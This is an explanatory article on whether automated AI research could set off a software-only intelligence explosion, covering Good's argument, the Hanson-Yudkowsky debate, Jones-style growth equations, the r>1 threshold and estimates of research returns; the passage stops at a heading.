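# Software-only intelligence explosion: whether automated AI research can sustain its own acceleration

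## What a software-only intelligence explosion is

A software-only intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve AI software, the improved systems do more and better AI research, and progress keeps accelerating even though the stock of computer chips and the number of human researchers stay the same. For example, if someone finds a way to run an AI system on half the computing power, a company can have twice as many copies doing research on the same chips.

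Some version of this loop already exists. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most new code at the companies that develop AI. The dispute is over whether the loop is strong enough for each round of improvement to make the next one come faster, or whether AI's boost to research will fade.

### Where AI progress comes from

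Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson trace AI progress to two sources in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. One source is more computing power, usually with more data. Their example is GPT-3, which was more or less a larger GPT-2. GPT-2 mostly produced babble, while GPT-3 could hold a conversation and write working code.

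The other source is better software, which Chan and colleagues define as "basically everything other than raw computer hardware". This includes a model's architecture, its training algorithm, later fine-tuning and prompting, and the "scaffolding", the surrounding program that lets a model use tools or work as an agent. They also count better research management, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and the environments in which models practise. Adding more internet text counts as scale, but a better method of filtering that text or generating exercises counts as software, and AI researchers could invent one using chips they already have.

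Computing power, or compute, needs dividing too, because "the same chips" do three different jobs:

- Training compute goes into the final runs that produce a finished model. These can take three months or more.
- Experiment compute goes into trials, in which researchers train small models or change one detail of a larger one to find out which ideas work.
- Inference compute runs finished models, whether they answer customers' questions or work as AI researchers.

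With a fixed stock of chips, a company that gives more chips to its AI researchers has fewer left for testing their ideas, so a huge artificial workforce need not bring equally huge progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reaches expert level at research while costing about as much to run as today's systems, the compute of a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. They want governments to consider making companies report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, because estimates of the feedback loop's strength depend on that split.

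Software progress is hard to measure. Some of it lets a system do the same work with less compute, which is naturally measured by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. OpenAI found, for example, that training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a 44-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency. Other software progress lets a system do things that no earlier system did, or do them far better. OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting GPT-3.5 to conversation, and Forethought doesn't estimate how much progress that was. The two kinds also overlap, since a company that learns to train more efficiently can either use less compute or train a stronger model with the same amount.

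### Software, chip designs and chip factories

Software is one of three routes by which AI could speed up its own development. The second is chip design, where AI could help engineers design better chips, which would then run more AI. Engineers have long used computers to design the next generation of computers, which is a weak form of this loop. The third is production, where AI could raise output, some of the output would pay for more chip factories, and the new chips would run more AI. Economists call the general pattern capital accumulation. Davidson and colleagues (2026), quoted in Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), call it an "economic feedback loop".

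The three differ most in the delay between a discovery and its use. A new chip design has to be manufactured before anyone can run anything on it, and a new factory takes years to build. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once. Better scaffolding can be used the same day, but an idea that only pays off in a newly trained model has to wait for a training run, which takes months rather than the years that chips take.

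Sceptics of an intelligence explosion have often pointed to how slowly chips are made. The software-only version removes that objection by assuming that no new chips arrive. Forethought makes this assumption for clarity, not as a forecast. Companies will presumably keep buying chips, which would make an explosion more likely than the software loop alone implies.

### From Good's argument to growth equations

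The British mathematician I. J. Good described such a loop in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a "baby Newton", educating it, teaching it how it was made, and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an explosive development in science", and he guessed that this would happen in 1978.

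He used the word again in his better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

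Every step of Good's argument except the last follows from his definition. The last step also requires the improvements to stay large enough and come quickly enough. Suppose the first machine designs a successor ten points better on some scale of ability, the successor adds five more points, the next adds two and a half, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none ever gets twenty points ahead of the first. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers supplied a premise that would fill this gap, the "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This premise is a claim about the world and could be false.

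Good was less certain than his wording suggests. In the 1962 essay he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he bet against it, and a footnote raises the possibility that a brain above a certain size would be impossible to organise. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make any progress. Sceptics now make a similar argument about AI research itself.

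Early experience supported the editor's view. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, reported that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon could not get their General Problem Solver, an early reasoning program, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko had done well in several fields but had not come up with good rules of thumb for itself. Solomonoff still expected success eventually and wrote equations for the loop, but his version relied on ever cheaper computers rather than better software.

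The fullest early argument over whether the loop would be strong enough took place on a blog in 2008, between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky argued that no earlier process of improvement had improved the thing driving it. Natural selection improved brains without being improved by them, and brains built up science without being rewired by it. An AI that rewrote its own thinking would have no such fixed part. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares the change to the difference between collecting the interest on a bond and reinvesting it. Yudkowsky concluded that such a process would either "peter out rapidly" or "go FOOM", his word for an extremely fast takeoff, and that anything in between would need "an exactly right law of diminishing returns". His evidence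 that returns do not diminish too badly was that evolution had turned ape brains into human ones under roughly constant pressure, apparently without needing exponentially more time for each gain.

Hanson replied that tools have always helped to improve other tools. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team publicly demonstrated the first computer mouse and a working hypertext system in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. In Hanson's view, improving tools takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community, so a small team cannot get far ahead with a few big ones. He also distrusted the mathematics, because anyone can get infinite growth on paper by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out the rest. For a real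 explosion, the loop must be "much stronger than contrary muting effects". Yudkowsky answered that human thinking has so many visible flaws that a machine could go well beyond it just by correcting them. Hanson replied that seeing a flaw doesn't mean knowing how to build something better, just as he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

Hanson had the stronger argument in that last exchange. Flaws show that there is room for improvement, but not how much work each improvement takes. The evidence from evolution has a similar weakness, because it concerns the development of intelligence up to the human level and is of little help in predicting progress beyond it. But Yudkowsky's either-or claim has held up better than one might expect, since steady growth in the simplest later models does require the opposing forces to cancel exactly. Neither man had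 a measurement of those forces.

Economists turned the argument for an intelligence explosion into mathematical models. In a paper first circulated in 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined what happens in models of economic growth when AI takes over the work, including the search for new ideas. They distinguished two kinds of explosion. In the first, growth rates rise without limit but output remains finite at every date. In the second, output becomes infinite within a finite time. More recent models apply the same approach to AI research. They calculate the size of the AI workforce by multiplying the available compute by the efficiency of AI software, so with fixed chips the workforce grows exactly as fast as the software improves. Progress then accelerates if the workforce grows fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

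Whether automated AI research can sustain its own acceleration depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another. If one per cent more researchers speed up progress by half a per cent, the elasticity is 0.5. Chan and colleagues add that factors other than diminishing returns could also slow progress, including shortages of compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and the time training runs take. Good did not address any of these when he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

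In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that the economists' approach models only an "efficiency explosion". Because its central variable is efficiency, it describes a growing number of equally intelligent AI researchers and has no term for the researchers becoming more intelligent. Ord thinks it may still serve as a lower bound on what could happen, since AI systems could also spend some of their effort on becoming more intelligent.

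### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Much of the public argument uses another phrase, recursive self-improvement, and authors mean at least three different things by it. Ord applies it to any feedback, even if humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon fade. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, whom Cunningham quotes, reserved it for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Davidson and colleagues use it for a feedback loop that leads to an intelligence explosion, so the feedback must be strong enough to cause one. Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which AI autonomously develops its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies speeds up and the gains compound.

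Whether recursive self-improvement has begun therefore depends on the definition. In Ord's sense, it had begun by 2022, when an AI system found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation that AI models perform constantly. In Favaro and Clark's sense, it had not happened by June 2026, as they said. Whether it has happened in the third sense depends on measurement. Full autonomy does not guarantee acceleration, because AI systems could find each successor harder to build than the last. Acceleration might also begin while people still do some of the work, if automation spreads quickly enough.

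An intelligence explosion requires self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that the growth rate of AI software or capability keeps rising even though no outside input grows. If algorithmic efficiency doubles in twelve months, then in nine, then in six, with the same chips and staff, the acceleration is self-sustaining for as long as that pattern lasts. A steady doubling every six months is very fast but does not qualify, and neither does a one-off tripling of the pace of research. Faster progress at a company that is also buying more chips is little evidence either way, because the chips may be the cause. The definition does not require growth to become infinite. Solomonoff warned that infinities in equations for this kind of growth usually mean that the equations are no longer valid.

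Capability, unlike efficiency, has no natural unit, but two measures are common. One is the time horizon: a system has a time horizon of four hours if it succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. This lets researchers compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if the newer model gets nearly everything right on the older one's tests. The choice of measure affects whether progress appears to accelerate. A time horizon that doubles every six months and an index that gains the same number of points every six months could describe the same progress, but on a graph with ordinary axes the time horizon curves upward while the index rises in a straight line.

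## The growth equation and the threshold for acceleration

Most attempts to quantify the feedback loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones wrote to describe technological progress in whole economies. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, the economic growth rate was proportional to the amount of research, so doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the number of researchers in industrialised economies had risen enormously without growth speeding up. In Jones's modified model, progress can become harder as technology advances. Long-run growth then depends on how fast the population grows, because a growing population supplies more researchers.

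### Jones's law applied to AI software

For AI software, the equation is:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is research labour, the thinking that humans and AI systems put into AI research. δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

λ (lambda), the duplication parameter, describes how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because some teams try the same idea and others lose time coordinating. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

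β (beta), the difficulty parameter, describes how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed into a growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

With a fixed staff, every doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, so at β = 1 the growth rate halves each time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up. One was removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data, and the other was correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. The remaining gains take more work to find.

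Both parameters therefore work against acceleration. A λ below 1 wastes part of every addition to the workforce, and a positive β means that the workforce has to keep growing just to maintain the pace. For steady progress, L^λ must grow as fast as A^β, which gives a simple rule:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β. If r is 2 and the research workforce grows by 10% a year, efficiency grows by about 20% a year.

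More intuitively, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains that the total matters because technology builds on all past effort, so a company that doubles its research staff overnight doesn't immediately have software twice as good. The growth equation leads to the same result. Tadepalli solves it and finds that A^β rises in proportion to accumulated research, after an allowance for duplication. If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, doubling the accumulated research eventually doubles the square root of A. This quadruples A, so efficiency doubles twice and r is 2.

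Because r relates two growth rates, economists can estimate it before research is automated, using data from years when humans did nearly all the work.

### What changes when AI does the research

So far the researchers have come from outside the equation, because companies had to hire them. Now suppose that AI does all the research. The size of the workforce is then the inference compute devoted to running AI researchers, K, multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

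L = K · A

Putting this into Jones's law gives:

dA/dt = δ · K^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If K is fixed, dividing by A again shows that the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates as the software improves if λ > β, or equivalently r > 1, and the growth rate falls if λ < β.

Neither δ nor K appears in that condition, so giving AI researchers twice as many chips would speed up every stage but could not turn a fading process into an accelerating one. Similarly, the jump in research labour when AI takes over from a few thousand people speeds up progress once, and r determines whether progress keeps accelerating afterwards.

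Growth can accelerate even when research has diminishing returns. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, r is 1.5. Doubling the number of researchers then raises the pace by only about half, and with a fixed staff, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about a quarter. But when efficiency doubles, the workforce doubles with it, and the gain from the extra researchers outweighs the extra difficulty, so the growth rate rises by about 15%.

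Forethought makes the same point with a toy model in which progress consists of writing papers. At the start, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and progress speeds up even though the work has become harder. If it takes six papers instead, and the one after that takes eighteen, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second, so progress slows down. The threshold between speeding up and slowing down is when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

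### How the doubling times change

In the equation, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table below gives times in months and assumes that the first doubling takes six months and that λ = 1, meaning no effort is wasted on duplication.

| r | β | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total for a 16-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 | 15.4 |
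| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 90 |

At r = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 20.5 months. Taken literally, the equation implies infinite efficiency by then. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field believes this would happen, but the equation may still describe a large part of the growth.

At r = 1, growth is exponential, with a doubling every six months for as long as the parameters hold. It is very unlikely that r would equal exactly 1 by chance, but Forethought suggests that people might keep it close to 1. They could add barriers when progress seemed too fast and remove them when it seemed too slow, much as governments did with COVID lockdowns.

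At r = 0.5, efficiency grows linearly, gaining the same amount every six months. Values between 0.5 and 1 give growth between linear and exponential, which can still produce a lot of progress if the process starts fast. Forethought works out a case with r = 0.7 in which the first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. This counts as a fizzle because each doubling takes longer than the last, yet efficiency rises about 30-fold in under a year.

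These figures all assume λ = 1. Duplication lowers λ, which leaves the threshold at r = 1 but makes growth speed up or slow down more gradually on either side of it. If r is still 2 but λ is 0.5, the first four doublings take 6, 5, 4.2 and 3.6 months, and the whole infinite series takes nearly 38 months instead of 20.5. An estimate of r alone can therefore show whether progress would accelerate, but not how sharply.

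The human population has gone through something like r > 1 before. According to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, it took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people meant more farmers and more people thinking of better ways to farm, so twice the population could produce more than twice the food. Ord recounts that in 1993 the economist Michael Kremer fitted equations of this kind to a million years of history and found that the population's percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size.

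That acceleration ended in the twentieth century, when richer families began to have fewer children and extra output no longer led to more people. The software loop doesn't have that weakness, since a company can use better software to get more AI researchers by running more copies. But the history shows that an accelerating loop can stop if any step in it fails, even one that had worked for thousands of years.

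### Adding up the feedback paths

In the derivation above, efficiency affects research only by increasing the number of AI researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) states the condition in a form that can handle longer chains of cause and effect. It draws an arrow from each quantity to whatever that quantity influences and gives each arrow an elasticity. The strength of a path is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total elasticity is the sum of the strengths of all paths from efficiency (A) back to the speed of its improvement (dA/dt). Growth accelerates if the total is above 1, is exponential if it is exactly 1, and slows toward zero if it is below 1.

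Jones's law with AI researchers has two such paths:

- The direct path runs from A to dA/dt and has an elasticity of 1 − β. It captures how existing progress makes further progress harder or easier.
- The labour path runs from A to L to dA/dt. One per cent more efficiency gives one per cent more researchers, and one per cent more researchers give λ per cent faster progress, so the product is 1 × λ.

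The total, 1 − β + λ, exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, which is the same condition as r > 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each path contributes 0.6 and the total is 1.2, so growth accelerates.

This form is useful when one of the links is weaker. Suppose one per cent more efficiency adds only half a per cent to useful research labour. The labour path drops to 0.3 and the total to 0.9, so the same λ and β now produce a fizzle. Growth would accelerate in this case only if r were above 2.

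Cunningham and colleagues put AI capability (C) in the middle of the loop, so that better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems do more research. After some rearranging, their condition becomes a product of three terms that must exceed 1:

(λ/β) × (elasticity of research effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to efficiency) > 1

The first term is r. If the other two multiply to 1, meaning that one per cent more efficiency leads to one per cent more research effort, the condition reduces to r > 1. Capability has no natural unit, but the product is the same on any scale. If a new scale doubles the percentage by which a given efficiency gain raises capability, it also halves the research effort that each per cent of capability adds.

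In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses r for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β, which is the total elasticity of the two paths. Both versions of r exceed 1 exactly when growth accelerates, but away from that threshold their values usually differ. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 in the sense used here and 1.5 in Ord's. With λ still 1 and β = 2, the values are 0.5 and 0.

The method of adding up paths also applies beyond software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of industries in which research in one makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

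### What the derivation assumes

The step L = K · A leaves out human researchers. As long as AI can do only part of the work, people must do the rest, and their tasks may slow overall progress. The growth equation also has research labour as its only input, with no term for data or for the compute needed to test ideas or train the next model. Cunningham and colleagues add several of these inputs to their model and note that a shortage of any of them could weaken the loop over time. Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, and says that the model therefore cannot be used to determine whether a lack of training or experiment compute would prevent an explosion.

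Jones's law also assumes that λ and β stay constant, so that each doubling of accumulated research yields the same number of doublings in efficiency. Forethought's theoretical reason for this is that researchers find the easier ideas first, so each step takes more effort than the last, but each idea tends to improve software by a percentage rather than by a fixed amount. The evidence is mostly indirect. Over several decades, the cost of transistors and of solar panels has fallen by a fairly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. These trends track production rather than research, however, and Forethought lists the assumption that λ and β are constant among the more likely sources of a mistake that would overturn its analysis.

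The parameters cannot stay constant forever, because at the physical limit of what a given stock of chips can do, further research would achieve nothing and r would be zero. Some parts of AI software may already be close to such limits. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, if the low-level code that runs a calculation uses 50% of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient. They expect "growth spurts", in which the loop accelerates for a while on whatever AI is best at improving and then stalls. Passing the threshold today would therefore not guarantee staying above it.

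Economists also disagree about Jones's law itself. Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes a rival school, which holds that a constant research effort on a given product can improve it at a steady exponential rate. On this view, growth in the research workforce failed to speed up the economy because the extra researchers went into developing a wider range of products. Trammell thinks Jones's explanation accounts for most of the fall in progress per researcher, but that people who model advanced AI have relied on it too heavily. One version of the rival theory puts a ceiling on how fast a given product can improve, however many researchers work on it. Perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. If AI software has such a ceiling, λ would shrink towards zero as the artificial workforce grew,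 and growth would stop accelerating and settle at a steady rate.

Even if progress keeps accelerating, it need not follow the curve in the table. Ord shows that if dA/dt were proportional to A · log(A), the growth rate would rise without limit, but efficiency would remain finite at every date. Jones's law cannot produce this pattern because it allows only powers of A. Ord also questions whether a continuous equation suits a process in which each new model takes months to build.

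The remaining assumption is that efficiency gains count as extra researchers. Forethought argues that halving the compute each AI researcher needs doubles the number that the same chips can run, and each does as much work as before. Most measurements, however, concern the compute needed to train a model rather than to run it. Forethought expects the two kinds of efficiency to improve at roughly similar rates, and points out that a company can also use a gain in training efficiency to train a more capable model. It counts an improvement in capability as a "doubling" of software if the improvement adds as much to AI's total cognitive output as doubling the number of copies would. This puts both kinds of progress on one scale, but values on that scale are hard to measure.

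Tadepalli objects that numbers cannot always make up for ability. If research labour is just a total, then some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The objection is strong against applying L = K · A to today's systems, which cannot yet do everything a leading researcher does. It is weaker once AI has fully automated the work, since the copies would then be as good as the people they replaced. At that stage the same reasoning supports Ord's suggestion that the equation gives a lower bound, because a more capable successor could be worth more than any number of extra copies of the current model.

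## Estimates of the returns to AI research effort

Under Jones's law, automated research accelerates if r is above 1. Economists estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Most central estimates for AI software lie between 1 and 2, but their ranges usually extend below 1, and they all come from years when the supply of chips was growing.

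### Dividing one growth rate by another

The measurement needs one change to the equation. Research effort, R, takes the place of research labour, because progress also depends on the compute that researchers use for experiments. Steady progress again requires R^λ to grow as fast as A^β. With g_A and g_R as the growth rates of efficiency and effort, this means:

λ · g_R = β · g_A

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

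Economists usually give these growth rates as natural logarithms. A quantity that doubles every year has a growth rate of ln 2, or 0.69, and one that triples has a rate of ln 3, or 1.10. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. If research effort only doubled each year while efficiency still tripled, r would be 1.6.

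Dividing the two growth rates gives a reliable r only when both quantities grow steadily. A team of constant size still makes progress, but its effort has a growth rate of zero, so the formula would make r infinite. The error can be large in less extreme cases too, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). They studied Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers publish its playing strength and the number of tests they run on proposed changes. Between 2013 and 2024, its efficiency (how little computing it needs to play at a given strength) grew by 55% a year, while the number of tests grew by 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but fitting the whole growth equation to 255 measurements gives 0.83.

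Stockfish, the software with the best data, is close to the threshold of r = 1. The fitted values are λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, so if testing effort grew in step with the engine's efficiency, each doubling of efficiency would take about 6% longer than the one before. The margin of error is wide enough that r could be slightly above 1. The input is a count of tests, which is closer to experiment compute than to researchers' thinking, so the result may not apply to a larger workforce with the same number of chips.

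### Estimates for other kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four fields with much poorer data. Two are branches of AI: computer vision and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The other two are SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true, and linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule.

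| Field | Period | Growth in efficiency | r | Range | Simple division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 55% a year | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | doubled every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | doubled every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | doubled every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
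| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | doubled every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

The ranges are 90% intervals, except for the chess engine, where Tadepalli calculated a 95% interval from the published standard error. For reinforcement learning, efficiency means how little practice a system needs to reach a given score, not how little compute.

For each of the last four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one measure of progress, the average rate over the whole period. This is not enough to determine both λ and β, so they started with a wide prior that gave r a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.5, then updated it on the data. They measured research effort by counting the distinct authors who published on each subject in OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications.

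The highest estimate in the table, for SAT solvers, has the weakest basis. It relies on a two-year doubling time that the survey inferred from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and another paper's statement that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. Nobody had measured it directly. The separate values of λ are also hard to believe, because the central estimate in all four fields is above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. The data constrain the ratio of the two parameters much better than either one alone, so they are of little use for predicting how sharply progress would accelerate.

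The survey did not cover language models, which matter most for automated research. Anson Ho, who co-wrote the survey, and Parker Whitfill estimated the returns for them in 2025 with the same method, measuring effort by the number of papers on deep learning and language. Tadepalli lists their result as 1.89 (range 1.07 to 3.21). For computer vision they got 1.26 (range 0.73 to 2.09), slightly lower than the earlier estimate for that field.

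Tadepalli published a newer estimate in October 2026. It uses staff growth at leading AI companies instead of papers, and puts r at 1.07 with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. At the central value, each doubling of accumulated research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the threshold of 2.

### How software compares with the rest of the economy

The best-known study of research returns outside AI is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors. It measures progress across the US economy by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Erdil and colleagues report that US productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27, and the method Bloom and his co-authors used gives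 0.32. If r is 0.32, doubling all the research ever done raises productivity by about 25%, compared with a 2.7-fold gain in software efficiency at the 1.44 estimated for computer vision.

Bloom and his co-authors also looked at individual industries, from agriculture to semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as showing that steady progress has required ever more research. This shows only that β is above zero, which is compatible with a high r. Computer chips are the clearest example. Forethought cites an earlier estimate by Davidson that r has been about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though both figures may be too high. Chip design needed more and more engineers, yet each doubling of accumulated research halved the cost of computing several times. These gains did not set off an explosion because better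 chips did not automatically produce more chip designers.

The well-known estimate for the whole economy is also uncertain. Erdil and colleagues refitted the data and got a similar r, about 0.25. But research and productivity had risen together so closely that 66 years of data contained only about as much information on the separate parameters as three independent observations would. They could not rule out, at the usual level of statistical significance, that research effort had no effect on productivity. Few economists would believe it had none, but they need other evidence to show that. It is also hard to count all the research that contributes to a technology, including AI. Bloom and his co-authors, for example, wanted to include the falling price of light, but could not work out how to count all the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had contributed to it.

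### How fast AI software improves

The most cited rate of progress for language models comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who compared 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli, they found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, halved every 8.4 months. Efficiency therefore grew about 2.7-fold a year (range 1.8 to 6.3), a figure usually rounded to 3. The data end before companies began training models to reason at length, so this is best treated as a historical rate.

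It also leaves out everything after pretraining. Two later estimates cover what Cunningham and colleagues call the "entire stack". Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated 3.5× a year, and Ho (2026) estimated 10×. The 95% interval for the lower estimate runs from about 2× to 37× a year, which makes the gap between the two less surprising.

The relevant quantity for automated research is the cost of running a model of a given ability, not of training it. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast this cost falls, using the prices of models that anyone can download. They tracked the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. Tadepalli reports their result as a gain of 3.2 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 6.8. The estimate covers only April 2024 to November 2025 and a small number of models, but it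 is close to the pretraining figure. Unadjusted prices fell far faster, by between 9 and 900 times a year depending on the test and the score. Those falls also include the effects of cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and savings that developers achieved by using more compute in training.

Forethought used unadjusted prices in its own estimate. It assumed that training efficiency doubled every 8 months and the cost of running models halved every 3.6 months, and chose a doubling time of 6 months, roughly midway between the two. That is a fourfold gain per year, which is probably somewhat high for efficiency alone because part of the fall in running costs came from hardware and profit margins. However, the estimate also leaves out some gains made after pretraining.

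At the other extreme, Gundlach and colleagues, in a second analysis, attribute nearly all of the gain in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023 to changes that help mainly in larger training runs. Without those changes, efficiency grew by only about 9% a year. Tadepalli includes this figure in a weighted average of four estimates, with half the weight on the price-based one, and gets a 2.5-fold gain per year. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which implies almost the same rate.

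Whether an explosion occurs in Tadepalli's simulations depends most on this rate. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 11% for learning the growth of research effort. Better records of how much compute companies use to train and run their models would therefore be especially valuable.

### Which research to count

For a given rate of progress, faster growth in research effort implies a lower r, but every measure of effort leaves something out. Counting papers misses work in neighbouring fields. The Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, uses residual connections, an idea that owed much to computer vision, but a count of language papers would omit the vision researchers who developed it. Ho and Whitfill point out that adding all vision papers would not solve the problem, since most have nothing to do with language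 models.

Staff counts at AI companies, by contrast, cover the people who build the leading models but leave out the academics whose ideas those people use. They also include people who do no research. The choice between a narrow and a broad count matters because, in a young field, a narrow count starts from a small base and so tends to grow much faster. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, while research and engineering staff across the sector has grown by about 23% a year, according to Tadepalli.

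Neither measure includes compute. Cunningham and colleagues propose averaging the growth rates of all inputs, weighting each by its share of research spending. The reasoning is that a company trying to get the most research for its money will keep buying more of whichever input helps most per dollar, until an extra dollar helps equally whichever input it buys. At that point, an input that takes up two thirds of the budget has an elasticity of about two thirds. Total spending would be a poor substitute, because compute prices fall quickly while wages do not, and no standard price index exists for this mix of inputs.

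Combining three rates of progress with three measures of effort shows how much depends on these choices. The values below come from simple division.

| Growth in efficiency | Staff across the sector (up 23% a year) | Staff at leading companies (2.4-fold a year) | Company staff and compute (3.2-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 5.3 | 1.3 | 0.96 |
| 3.5-fold a year | 6.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
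| 10-fold a year | 11.1 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

The last column comes closest to the definition of research effort because it includes both people and compute. It is probably too low, though, because it leaves out academic research, where staff and compute have grown more slowly than at AI companies. The first column is almost certainly too high, because it leaves out compute and compares progress in the best models with the growth of a workforce that mostly does not work on them.

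The 3-fold rate also covers a different period, 2012 to 2023, while the company figures begin in late 2022. Because efficiency gains lag behind hiring, r could look too low even if both figures covered the same years. This problem is likely to get worse. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. Research effort may now be growing much faster than 3-fold a year, and nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

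### Forethought's reasons for expecting r above 1

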